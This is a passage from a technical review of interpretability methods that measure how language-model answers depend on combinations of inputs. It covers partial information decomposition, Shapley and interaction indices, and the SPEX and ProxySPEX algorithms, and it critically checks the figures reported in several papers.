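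One of the paper's examples shows why low synergy doesn't mean that a model ignored the image. Asked to identify Massachusetts on a map, Gemma3 strongly favoured Vermont with the text alone and answered correctly with both inputs, yet the estimated synergy was zero. Xiu and colleagues say that the image overrode a mistaken belief instead of creating new information with the text. But with the question and options hidden, the model can't tell from the image which letter to choose. Gemma3 needed both inputs to get this answer right, and rerunning it with each input removed in turn would have shown this.

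Larger models in the same family tended to have a greater share of synergy on MMBench and POPE. Xiu and colleagues compared small, medium and very large versions in five families, for a total of ten steps up in size. The share of synergy rose in nine of these steps, while the share of text-unique information rose in four. Accuracy also rose in nine, but not the same nine. Between the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy rose by 1.3% while the share of synergy fell by 6.3%.

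### Layers and training stages

To find where synergy arises inside a model, Xiu and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which feeds the hidden state of an intermediate layer into the model's final output layer and reads off a prediction. They repeated the decomposition at every layer on MMBench and PMC-VQA and describe three phases:

1. In the early layers, there is almost no information about the answer.
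2. From the middle layers on, text-unique information builds up and peaks at the second-to-last layer. Synergy also appears during this phase, then often weakens.
3. At the last layer, synergy jumps and text-unique information drops sharply.

This pattern rests on less evidence than the 26-model comparison. The researchers chose six models but left out two, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, because the logit lens gave no meaningful predictions at their intermediate layers. One of the other four, InternVL3-2B, didn't show the final drop in text-unique information. The lens itself may also cause part of the jump at the end. Training fits a model's output layer to the last hidden state, so predictions read from earlier states may be poor even when those states contain the relevant information.

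The training experiment used LLaVA-1.5, whose developers trained it in two stages. The first, *alignment pretraining*, updates only the part that translates image features into the language model's embeddings. The second, *visual instruction tuning*, also updates the language model. Xiu and colleagues reproduced the training for the 7B and 13B versions and saved four checkpoints from each stage. Synergy and text-unique information stayed low throughout the first stage and rose markedly in the second. Synergy grew more in the 7B model, while text-unique information grew more in the 13B model. In the other model families, by contrast, larger models tended to gain synergy.

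The confidence threshold may partly explain the low readings in early layers and early training. If a model puts little probability on the option letters, the method replaces those probabilities with an even split, and the question contributes almost no information. A model that hasn't yet learned to answer with a letter would therefore show little synergy even if it could describe the image well. The robustness tests varied the threshold only between 0.2 and 0.4, and only on finished models.

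The same issue may affect the correlation between synergy and accuracy. Xiu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its first token was the right letter, and some older models, such as InstructBLIP and Fuyu, often replied in sentences. Poor formatting could lower both the accuracy and the synergy of such a model. Two of the 26 models can't produce a rank correlation of 0.75 on their own, so formatting probably explains only a small part of the correlation.

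### Premises and claims in student essays

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, measured the probability of one particular text, so they didn't need a list of options. They started from 402 student essays in which annotators had marked the claims and their supporting premises, and selected the 325 claims with exactly two premises. The premises are the sources and the claim is the target. They used a language model, Llama 3.2-3B, to compute the probability of each claim after both premises, after each one alone, and after neither, which covers all four conditions. The model is used only for measurement, since students wrote the claims.

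The information that premise x₁ gives about claim y, which has n tokens, is

i(y;x₁) = [log₂ p(y|x₁) − log₂ p(y)] / n,

and the formula for both premises together has the same form. The result is in bits per token. Goodall and colleagues used MMI for redundancy, the measure that takes the smaller of the two single-source amounts.

On average, the first premise gave 0.84 bits per token, the second 0.82, and both together 1.34. The decomposition gave 0.63 bits of redundancy, 0.32 bits of synergy, and about 0.20 bits unique to each premise. Because the synergy is positive, Goodall and colleagues conclude that the premises together provide more information than the sum of their separate contributions.

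Their own figures contradict this, because the separate contributions add up to 1.66 bits, more than the 1.34 that the premises give together. When both premises make the claim more likely, positive synergy under MMI means only that the two together are more informative than the better one alone. The whole-minus-sum score tests the researchers' statement directly. They report an average score of −0.34 for two premises (the averages above imply −0.31), and the score was positive for only 32% of the two-premise claims.

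The score fell to −0.87 for claims with three premises and −1.41 for claims with four. Goodall and colleagues conclude that extra premises increasingly overlap, but some of the fall occurs because the score gives redundancy more weight as the number of sources grows. The joint information per premise also fell, from 0.73 bits with two premises to 0.57 with three and 0.48 with four, which is better evidence of overlap.

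### Unrelated premises score more synergy

Goodall and colleagues also paired each claim with two premises from other essays. These shuffled pairs had more synergy than the original pairs, but they should have had less if synergy reflected the way premises combine in an argument. The last two rows below are calculated from the published averages.

| Bits per token | Real premises | Shuffled premises |
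|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Unique to first premise | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| Unique to second premise | 0.19 | −0.23 |
| Synergy | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Total from both premises | 1.34 | 0.18 |
| Whole-minus-sum score | −0.31 | +0.39 |

The researchers explain in their supplement that unrelated premises give almost no information separately, so MMI counts whatever information the pair gives jointly as synergy. This joint information might come from general regularities that appear whenever two texts precede a third. They therefore argue that the lower figure for real premises doesn't mean they combine more weakly.

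The explanation is incomplete, because the shuffled premises have a synergy of 0.51 bits but give only 0.18 bits in total. The rest of the synergy comes from the negative unique terms. An unrelated premise on its own makes the claim less likely on average, presumably because the language model assigns higher probability to sentences that fit with their neighbours. The published figures imply that the researchers set redundancy to zero when a premise had this effect, since the unique terms couldn't otherwise be negative. Synergy must then be large enough to offset the negative terms and bring the sum to the correct total.

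The same arithmetic appears in the paper's clearest example of synergy, where the claim is that keeping up a higher pace is important. One premise alone lowered the claim's probability by 0.78 bits per token, the other alone raised it by 0.30, and the two together raised it by 2.13. The synergy is 2.61 bits, more than the pair's total information, because it includes the 0.78 bits needed to undo the first premise's negative effect. The two premises may well combine here, but the calculation doesn't show whether they do or whether this is the same recovery seen with unrelated texts.

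The evidence for redundancy is better. Real premises had about five times as much redundancy as shuffled ones, and redundancy was higher when the two premises were similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.23). Unique information also rose with the similarity between a premise and the claim, with correlations of about 0.40. Goodall and colleagues defend the synergy measure with a test on small networks that had learned logic gates. For XOR, the measure correctly gave more than 0.8 bits of synergy. This test shows that the formula works when a network's probabilities fit the task, but not that the 0.32 bits of synergy in the essays come from the arguments.

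Measured synergy also depended on the redundancy measure and on how premises were removed. A second redundancy measure, which counts overlap only where the premises shift the claim's probability in the same direction, reduced mean synergy from 0.32 to 0.15 bits. The removal method mattered more. In the main analysis, Goodall and colleagues deleted the premise. When they instead left it in place and blocked the language model's attention to it, mean synergy became −0.09 bits, and synergy changed sign for 59% of the claims. They attribute this to the hidden text, which still pushes the claim to a later position in the sequence. They consider deletion the right choice for the essays because the premises don't respond to each other.

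Replacing the language model changed the balance between synergy and redundancy. The difference in the last column is the whole-minus-sum score.

| Language model | Synergy | Redundancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.32 | 0.63 | −0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.30 | +0.51 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.21 | 0.17 | +1.03 |

Goodall and colleagues report that their key effects held for all three models, and mean synergy was positive for each. But the joint information is greater than the sum of the separate contributions for two models and less than the sum for the model used in the main analysis. The texts were identical, so this difference comes from the model used for the measurement. The paper gives the synergy of shuffled premises only for Llama, so it is unclear whether the other two models' positive scores are higher than shuffled premises would produce.

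### Repetition in written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can be repetitive. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use PID to find the repetitive steps. For each step, the two sources are the step itself and all the earlier steps, and the target is the final answer. A step that repeats an earlier calculation should have high redundancy with the earlier steps, while one that supplies a missing piece should have unique or synergistic information.

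A single solution gives only one sample of each step, so there is no variation to measure. Halder and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini, or GPT-5-mini for harder competition problems, rewrite each problem and its solution with different numbers up to 50 times. They kept only versions with the same number of steps. An embedding model turned the earlier steps, the current step and the answer into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorted each of the three into 10 groups. They then used CVX, Liang and colleagues' estimator for discrete data, to calculate Bertschinger's measure from the frequencies of the group combinations. They had at most about 50 solutions from which to estimate the probabilities of 1,000 possible combinations.

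Because another model writes the variants, the result describes how the written steps relate to the written answer. The result would be the same if the original model had reached its answer before writing any of the steps.

The repetition score for a step is

R − η · max(U, S),

where R is redundancy, U is the information unique to the current step, S is synergy, and η is a constant of at least 1. The method labels a step repetitive if the score is positive. The main test used about 750 problems from a benchmark called PRMBench, which labels the redundant steps. Halder and colleagues tuned a cut-off on separate data and then classified the steps with 61.91% accuracy. Measuring the similarity of the embeddings gave 51.60%, and measuring how much each step reduced uncertainty about the next token gave 48.38%. The method is therefore better than these two alternatives but still wrong on more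 than a third of the steps. Halder and colleagues don't report what share of the steps were redundant, so it isn't clear how much better it is than always giving the commoner label.

The researchers also counted the repetitive steps in each solution and compared the count with the solution's length. On grade-school maths problems, the correlation was 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 0.91 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Some correlation is expected, because a longer solution usually has more steps that could be counted as repetitive. The researchers also averaged the solutions within groups of similar length before calculating the correlations, which removes much of the variation between individual solutions and so tends to raise the correlations.

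Halder and colleagues then used the count to choose training data. For each of 1,000 problems, they had one correct solution from QwQ and one from DeepSeek, and they built training sets with different proportions of the more repetitive solution. Models trained on less repetitive solutions wrote shorter answers, while accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 89.5%. The researchers report no comparison with simply choosing the shorter solution, so we can't tell whether using the decomposition has any benefit over selecting by length.

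In the paper's basic example of synergy, one step calculates 3x, the next calculates 2y, and the answer is 3x + 2y. Neither step alone determines the answer, so the information is mostly synergistic, even though the system only adds its inputs, as in Barrett's Gaussian example. When the researchers added random errors to one step, synergy fell as the errors became more frequent, as it should. The estimated amount of synergy is less reliable than its direction of change. For one step of a word problem, the estimate rose from 0.12 to 0.22 to 0.34 as the number of clusters increased from 10 to 15 to 20. The largest term for that step was the same each time, so the method may still identify which kind of information dominates even when it can't determine how much synergy there is.

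## The view that joint dependence is an interaction between masked inputs

Information decomposition usually describes a population of cases, but a customer who wants to know why the agent approved a refund is asking about a single answer. Interaction scoring measures how likely the model is to give that answer when it has only some of its sources.

### A number for every subset of sources

A *value function* v assigns a number v(S) to each subset S of the sources that the tester could keep while masking the rest. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n sources, so the refund table, which has two sources, has four rows. v(∅) measures what the model can do with only the question and its parametric knowledge.

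For text, the usual value is the likelihood of the original answer. The tester saves the answer R that the model gave with all its sources, and then calculates the probability that the model would produce exactly R from the question Q and the sources in S:

v(S) = p(R|S,Q) = ∏ p(rⱼ|S,Q,r₁,…,rⱼ₋₁).

For each subset, the tester feeds the model the original answer's tokens rⱼ one at a time and multiplies their probabilities, instead of having the model write a new answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this value to find the sources that caused a statement, which may not be the sources that support it. If the agent misreads the policy and wrongly refuses a refund, the policy doesn't support the refusal, but deleting the policy may make the refusal less likely.

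A tester can examine one statement in a longer answer by calculating its probability given the sources and the words before it. This can hide joint dependence. Suppose the answer states that the parcel arrived 12 days ago, that the refund window is 30 days, and that a refund is therefore allowed. The conclusion follows from the earlier words, so it remains likely even when both sources are removed. A tester interested in the conclusion should score the whole answer, or ask for the conclusion without an explanation before it.

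Another option is to let the model write a new answer for each subset and have a language model grade it. This works without the model's probabilities, which a tester of a commercial system may be unable to see, but the grades can be unreliable. *MaxShapley* reports average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 for two answers that mean the same thing to a human reader. Calculating an interaction between two sources combines four such grades, so errors of this size could easily create a false interaction or hide a real one.

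A value function also treats the sources as an unordered set. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) explicitly requires this, but language models process their sources in sequence. In a test of *MaxShapley* on 30 questions, agreement with human labels was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random. The tester therefore has to keep the order fixed or average over several orders.

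### One score per source

Most methods for retrieved text use *additive attribution*, which gives each source one score and has no term for combinations. The simplest method removes one source at a time. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) delete each sentence in turn and use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far this shifts the model's predictions for every token of the answer. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and at most 1 bit. They treat the sentence with the largest total shift as the main source. Accuracy was about 10.7% higher on average than with earlier methods.

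Li and colleagues' method needs one run per sentence, or about 94 runs for an average question from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several facts. They check only the top sentence against the human labels, so the method can succeed on a question that needs two facts after finding only one.

Removing one source at a time also gives misleading totals. In the refund table, removing the policy lowers the probability by 0.35 and removing the order record lowers it by 0.40. These add up to 0.75, but the two sources together raise the probability by only 0.45. The total is too high because each removal also eliminates the benefit of combining the sources, so that benefit is counted twice. When either source is sufficient on its own, removing just one has no effect, so both scores are zero.

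Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove many sources at once. They keep or delete each sentence at random with equal probability, calculate the likelihood of the original answer, and repeat this for a number of random subsets. They then fit a *surrogate*, a simple model that predicts the value of a subset:

logit v(S) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the sources i in S.

The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Each weight wᵢ is the score of one sentence. LASSO, the fitting method, suits this task because it favours solutions in which most weights are zero, and a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to fit the surrogate to a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. Removing both had nearly the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one separately, so a linear surrogate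 fitted well.

The tester chooses the number of runs, and the benefit of extra runs soon declines. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this method on questions about Wikipedia pages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.329 with 8 runs to 0.405 with 64, but only to 0.412 with 256.

### Shapley values and three ways to afford them

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it. Add the sources one at a time in a random order and record how much v changes when each one arrives. The Shapley value of source i is its average change over all orders:

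φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)],

where S ranges over the subsets that don't contain i. In the refund table, the policy adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The record adds 0.10 or 0.40, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

No other method of scoring single sources satisfies all four of these axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the whole gain, v(all sources) − v(∅).
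- **Symmetry:** two sources with the same effect on every subset get the same score.
- **Linearity:** if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Dummy:** a source that never changes the value gets zero.

An exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ subsets. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, reduce the computation by sampling. They use at most 10 runs per document, or 100 of the 1,024 subsets for ten documents. They estimate the Shapley values by regression on random selections of these runs, and average 200 estimates. They compare each document's influence on the answer with its position in the search results. Depending on the dataset and the models, the top search result was not among the three most influential documents for 16.0% to 77.5% of questions.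 The researchers call this "wasted retrieval", but duplication may explain some of it. If several documents state the same fact, they share the credit for it, and each may rank below a document that alone supplies a less important fact.

In *MaxShapley*, a language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a subset of sources is the sum, over the key points, of the best support score from any source in it. The Shapley values can then be computed by sorting the scores, without rerunning the system on any subset. On MuSiQue, the method used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values. Its choice of sources had a Jaccard index of 0.88 with the human labels (the number of sources in both sets divided by the number in either).

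But this value function can't represent an answer that needs two sources together. If the policy scores 0.4 for supporting the verdict and the order record scores 0.5, the pair scores 0.5, the same as the record alone. Because the function takes the highest score, the presence of one source can never make another more helpful.

Xiao and colleagues replace the language model with a lookup. For every token in the context, they store an embedding of the text before it. To explain a token in the answer, they find the context tokens whose preceding text is most similar to the text before that token. A subset of context tokens has a value of 1 if the token in it with the most similar preceding text matches the answer token, and 0 otherwise. On QuoteSum, where annotators marked the passage behind each short answer, this method chose the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama-3, while comparing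 the model's hidden states did so 83.9% of the time.

Their calculation gives exact Shapley values for the lookup, not the language model, in time proportional to the number of context tokens. A subset has a value of 1 only if it contains a token that would have a value of 1 alone, so the lookup can't represent a need for two passages either. Both methods may be good at finding relevant text, but neither can measure joint dependence.

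### What the single scores hide

The interaction between two sources is the part of their effect that separate effects can't explain:

v(both) − v(policy) − v(record) + v(neither) = 0.95 − 0.55 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.30.

Negation is a simple example in text. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, point out that a model that judges the sentiment of a sentence is flawed if it shows no interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, such as "good".

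Shapley values include the interaction but don't report it separately. The policy's score of 0.20 is the 0.05 it adds on its own plus half of the interaction, and the record's score of 0.25 is the 0.10 it adds on its own plus the other half. The next table gives the scores for the four patterns from the first section.

| Pattern | Shapley value of policy | Shapley value of record | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
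| Both sources needed | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.30 |
| Either sufficient | 0.225 | 0.225 | −0.45 |
| Each adds its own part | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither used | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same when both sources are needed as when each adds its own part, and only slightly different when either source is sufficient. Estimating them more carefully would not let the tester tell these systems apart, but the interaction has a different sign in each case.

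*TracLLM* (2025) proves a result that illustrates the same limit. Any passage that contains part of the critical text has a positive Shapley value, whether the output needs all of the critical text or any one piece is enough. This guarantee is useful for finding the critical text. But with two such passages and an output that either appears or doesn't, each passage has a value of ½ in both cases, so the values don't distinguish one case from the other.

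A linear surrogate has the same problem. The best linear fit to the four refund probabilities also gives weights of 0.20 and 0.25. It predicts 0.425, 0.625, 0.675 and 0.875, each off by 0.075. A user can see the interaction in these errors, but not in the weights alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit logits instead of probabilities, and the size of an interaction depends on this choice of scale.

### Möbius coefficients

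With more than two sources, the tester needs a term for every combination. The *Möbius coefficient* of a set S is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where T ranges over all subsets of S, including S itself and the empty set. For the refund table, the coefficients are 0.50 for the empty set, 0.05 for the policy, 0.10 for the record and 0.30 for the pair. Adding the coefficients of every set contained in S gives back v(S), so the coefficients contain exactly the same information as the value function.

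Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, treat these coefficients as the only complete account of the interactions. They call the effects "synergies", but these are differences in a model's output, not amounts of information as in PID.

For three sources, the coefficient of the whole set is

m(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅).

Suppose the shop also requires an inspection of the returned item, and the agent approves the refund only if it has the policy, the order record and the inspection report. The value is 1 with all three and 0 with fewer. The coefficient of the three together is 1, and all the others are 0.

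Some coefficients are harder to interpret. In the earlier example where an answer needs any two of three passages, each pair has a coefficient of 1. These add up to 3, but the value with all three passages is only 1, so the coefficient of the whole set is −2. The negative coefficient only corrects for the overlap between the pairs and doesn't mean that the third passage is harmful, but a reader who saw only the −2 would probably misunderstand it.

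There are also too many coefficients for most purposes. Ten documents produce 1,024 coefficients, and 20 produce more than a million. Researchers therefore often report coefficients only for single documents and pairs, and have to decide what to do with the effects of larger sets.

### Four interaction indices

An *interaction index* summarises how a group of sources interacts. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) credits Grabisch with extending the idea from pairs to larger groups in 1997, and Grabisch and Roubens with its first axioms in 1999. The indices below all use the interaction between sources i and j when some set T of other sources is already present:

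Δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ ij) − v(T ∪ i) − v(T ∪ j) + v(T).

In the shop with inspections, the interaction between the policy and the record is 0 without the inspection report and 1 with it. The four indices differ in how they average over such cases and in the scores they give single sources. All of them satisfy versions of the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms.

**The Shapley interaction index** averages over the sets T with the weights

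|T|!(n − |T| − 2)!/(n − 1)!.

The Shapley interaction index satisfies a *recursive axiom*: the interaction between two sources is the first source's Shapley value when the second is always present, minus its Shapley value when the second is absent. The index doesn't satisfy efficiency, which requires all the scores to add up to the whole gain, because the single-source scores are ordinary Shapley values and already add up to that gain without the interaction scores. In the refund table, the single-source scores are 0.20 and 0.25 and the interaction score is 0.30, so the total is 0.75 instead of 0.45.

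**The Banzhaf interaction index** gives every set T the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻². It also satisfies the recursive axiom, but it satisfies *2-efficiency* instead of efficiency. Under 2-efficiency, if the tester merges two sources into one, the merged source's score is the sum of their separate scores. This is useful when it isn't clear whether two neighbouring passages should count as one source or two.

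**The Shapley–Taylor index** restores efficiency and drops the recursive axiom. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that without efficiency, the Shapley interaction index can exaggerate interactions or give them the wrong sign. When the largest groups reported are pairs, their index for a pair is

(2/n) · Σ Δᵢⱼv(T)/C(n − 1, |T|),

where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1. A single source gets only what it adds to an empty input. Their additional axiom, *interaction distribution*, requires the effect of a larger set to go entirely to the largest groups reported. In a report limited to pairs, the pairs therefore absorb all effects of three or more sources.

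In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) object that Shapley–Taylor gives too much weight to the largest groups and too little to single sources. They use weighted least squares to choose the scores whose sums best predict the value function, requiring an exact match for the empty set and the full set. These scores satisfy efficiency but neither the recursive axiom nor interaction distribution.

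The next table shows each index's values for the shop with inspections, where the only effect has size 1 and requires all three sources.

| Index | Efficiency | What else it satisfies | Each pair | Each single source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | No | Recursive axiom | ½ | ⅓ | 2½ |
| Banzhaf interaction | No | Recursive axiom, 2-efficiency | ½ | ¼ | 2¼ |
| Shapley–Taylor | Yes | Interaction distribution | ⅓ | 0 | 1 |
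| Faith-Shap | Yes | Best fit to the value function | ½ | −⅙ | 1 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf indices give each pair the same share of an effect that needs three sources, but different shares of an effect that needs more. If an effect needs four sources, each pair gets ⅓ under the Shapley index and ¼ under the Banzhaf index.

Faith-Shap gives the single sources negative scores because the scores for the three pairs add up to 1½, so the single-source scores must add up to −½ to bring the total to 1. These negative scores don't mean that any source made the answer less likely. The resulting surrogate predicts −⅙ for each source alone, ⅙ for each pair, and 1 for all three, while the true values are 0, 0 and 1.

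### Reasonable axioms and opposite conclusions

Only one method of scoring single sources satisfies the four axioms of linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that this is no longer true when the scores include pairs, so several indices can satisfy all four axioms and give different scores.

Different indices can lead to opposite conclusions. In the example where any two of three passages are enough, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair ⅓ and each single passage zero, while Faith-Shap does the reverse. A user would conclude from the Shapley–Taylor scores that the answer came entirely from combinations of passages, and from the Faith-Shap scores that the passages only added their separate contributions. The Faith-Shap scores are misleading here because no single passage gives the answer. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices also give every pair zero, because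 each pair has an interaction of +1 without the third passage and −1 with it, and these average to zero.

Efficiency alone does little to narrow the choice of index. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) generalises Shapley–Taylor by varying the weight given to each order of adding the sources. Every version is efficient, but an uneven weighting may violate symmetry. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes that some indices' scores also depend on the size of the largest group reported. In the shop with inspections, a Shapley–Taylor report limited to pairs gives each pair ⅓. If the report includes groups of three, each pair gets 0 and the group of three gets 1.

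Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that researchers should choose a method according to their goal. A stronger reply to the objection is that choosing a method only means choosing how to summarise the same facts. Tsai and colleagues point out that any value function is a sum of all-or-nothing effects, like the one in the shop with inspections, each multiplied by its Möbius coefficient. All four indices satisfy linearity, so each index is the same sum with a fixed share for every effect.

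In the any-two-of-three example, each pair has a coefficient of 1 and the set of three has a coefficient of −2. With the shares in the table, a pair's score is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0 under Faith-Shap and 1 − 2 × ⅓ = ⅓ under Shapley–Taylor. If a surrogate accurately predicts the output for every subset, a tester can calculate the surrogate's Möbius coefficients and convert them into any of the indices.

This makes much of the argument over axioms testable by experiment. The tester can mask new combinations of sources and compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's actual outputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this by measuring the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over random subsets of sources. SPEX and ProxySPEX extend the approach to surrogates that include interactions among hundreds of sources.

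I find the reply convincing only for surrogates that include the larger interactions.

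## Finding the combinations that matter among hundreds of passages

A surrogate can include the larger interactions only if the tester finds them, and a long context has too many to try one by one. A context of 128 sentences contains 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples. The interaction indices described above score every group up to a chosen size, so the computation grows quickly with the length of the context. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) could feasibly score groups of four on inputs with up to 15 sources, groups of three with up to 31, and pairs with up to 63. On longer inputs, they could compare SPEX only with methods that score single sources.

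SPEX avoids listing every group by assuming that the value function is *sparse* and *low-degree*. Sparse means that few combinations have much effect, and low-degree means that each of those combinations contains only a few sources. If a question needs three sentences out of 128, nearly all of the 341,376 possible triples should have no effect on the answer.

Some independent evidence supports sparsity. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports interactions for 20 inputs across several combinations of language model and dataset. A few were large, and the vast majority were close to zero. But "close to zero" here means small compared with the largest interaction, and many small effects can still add up.

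### Fourier coefficients of a value function

SPEX and its successor, ProxySPEX, both write the value function as a sum with one term for every combination T:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T).

S is the set of sources the tester keeps, and |S∩T| is the number of T's sources among them. F(T) is the *Fourier coefficient* of T. It has a plus sign when the tester keeps an even number of T's sources and a minus sign when the number is odd. Averaging the outputs over all 2ⁿ subsets with the same signs gives the coefficient back:

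F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S).

For the refund table, the coefficients are 0.65 for the empty set, −0.10 for the policy, −0.125 for the order record, and 0.075 for the pair. The single-source coefficients are negative only because a source gets a minus sign when it is present. With both sources present, the sum is 0.65 + 0.10 + 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.95, which matches the table. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction of 0.30. The best linear surrogate missed every row of the table by the same 0.075.

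Möbius coefficients contain the same information as Fourier coefficients, but Kang and colleagues found that an algorithm based on them failed in practice because it amplified noise. A Möbius coefficient for three sources adds and subtracts eight outputs, so if the outputs have independent errors of equal size, the coefficient's error is about 2.8 times as large. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so such errors tend to cancel. Once the tester has the large Fourier coefficients, a simple formula converts them into Möbius coefficients.

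The choice also affects what counts as sparse. An effect that requires five particular sources has one Möbius coefficient but 32 Fourier coefficients, all of the same size.

### SPEX treats a combination as a message to decode

SPEX chooses all its masks before the first run. It gives every sentence a random eight-bit code. Each of the 256 possible eight-bit patterns defines a mask, which keeps a sentence if the pattern and the sentence's code share a 1 in an odd number of positions. The tester runs the model on all 256 masks and records how likely the original answer is under each.

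A Fourier transform of these 256 outputs gives 256 sums. Each combination adds its coefficient to just one sum, determined by the codes of the sentences in the combination. With 128 sentences, about 2¹²⁰ combinations share each sum. The sums would be useless if most combinations mattered, but if only a few do, a sum will often contain just one large coefficient.

On HotpotQA questions with 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX found an average of 73 coefficients. If 73 coefficients fell at random into 256 sums, about three quarters would not share a sum with any other. To separate the rest, SPEX repeats the procedure with two more sets of random codes, because combinations that share a sum under one set will probably not share one under another.

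When a sum contains one large coefficient, SPEX identifies the combination it belongs to by *shifting* the masks. It picks a group of sentences and, in all 256 masks, removes each one where it was kept and keeps it where it was removed. The coefficient changes sign if the combination contains an odd number of sentences from the group. For example, if the combination consists of sentences 4, 17 and 90, the sign changes when the group is sentence 17 alone, but not when it is sentences 4 and 17.

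Reversing each sentence separately would identify the combination, but it would take 128 shifts. SPEX needs far fewer because it takes its groups from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code in digital communication. The sender adds check bits to a message, each recording whether a certain group of message bits contains an odd number of 1s. If noise flips a few bits, the receiver can work out which ones from the pattern of failed checks. In SPEX, the sentences in the combination correspond to the flipped bits, and the sign changes correspond to the failed checks.

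The signs can be wrong because smaller coefficients in the same sum act as noise. Kang and colleagues set the strength of the code to 5, which guarantees correct decoding if the number of sentences in the combination plus the number of wrong signs is at most 5. The search can therefore still identify a combination of three sentences when two signs are wrong, and the largest combination it can find has roughly five sentences. Kang and colleagues also use a refinement that gives less weight to signs whose measured values are close to zero.

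The last step is *message passing*. After SPEX decodes a combination, it estimates its coefficient and subtracts that coefficient from the sums that contain it under the other sets of codes. A sum that used to contain two large coefficients may now contain only one, which SPEX can then decode. SPEX repeats this until it finds no more combinations.

The approximate number of model runs is

3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ n,

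for the three sets of codes, the 256 masks in each, and the shifts. For 128 sentences, this gives 26,880. The actual number is somewhat higher. BCH codes come in fixed lengths, and the one that fits 128 sentences needs 40 shifts, plus the unshifted masks, so the total is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488. Kang and colleagues list this figure for every input with 93 to 215 sources. All the runs can take place in parallel, but they explain only one answer.

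### ProxySPEX fits decision trees to random masks

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed that when a combination has a large coefficient, the smaller combinations within it usually do too. By also assuming this *hierarchy*, they reduce the number of runs, because the search can start with single sources and build up from those that matter.

Decision trees already work this way. A tree predicts through a series of splits, for example on whether the policy is present and then on whether the order record is. At each split, the training procedure picks the source that most improves the prediction. In *gradient boosting*, each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, and the final prediction is the sum of all the trees' predictions.

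ProxySPEX masks sources at random, runs the model on each masked input, and fits boosted trees to the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, working up from the bottom of each tree. At each split on a source, averaging the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients of terms without that source, and half their difference (absent minus present) gives the coefficients of terms with it.

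Take a tree for an agent that approves a refund only if it has both sources. The lower split is on the record, with a value of 0 if the record is absent and 1 if it is present. This gives a constant of ½ and a coefficient of −½ for the record. The upper split is on the policy, and its other branch is always 0. Combining the branches gives

v = ¼ − ¼ (policy) − ¼ (record) + ¼ (pair),

where each bracket lists the combination that the coefficient belongs to. ProxySPEX does this for every tree, adds the results, and keeps only the largest coefficients. On movie reviews and image captions, about 200 were enough to predict the model's output as well as the full set did.

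For n inputs, the number of runs is α·n·log₂ n, and Butler and colleagues tried values of α from 2 to 8. With 128 sentences, the largest setting needs 7,168 runs, less than a quarter of SPEX's 31,488. Their claim of ten times fewer runs refers to the number needed to match SPEX's accuracy on reviews and captions. At a fixed α, the saving shrinks as inputs get longer. With 512 words, the largest setting needs 36,864 runs, while SPEX with its usual settings needs 39,168.

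Even 7,168 runs is a lot for a single answer. The linear surrogate of Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 runs in their example with 98 sentences, so a tester needs a good reason to expect interactions before doing over 200 times as many.

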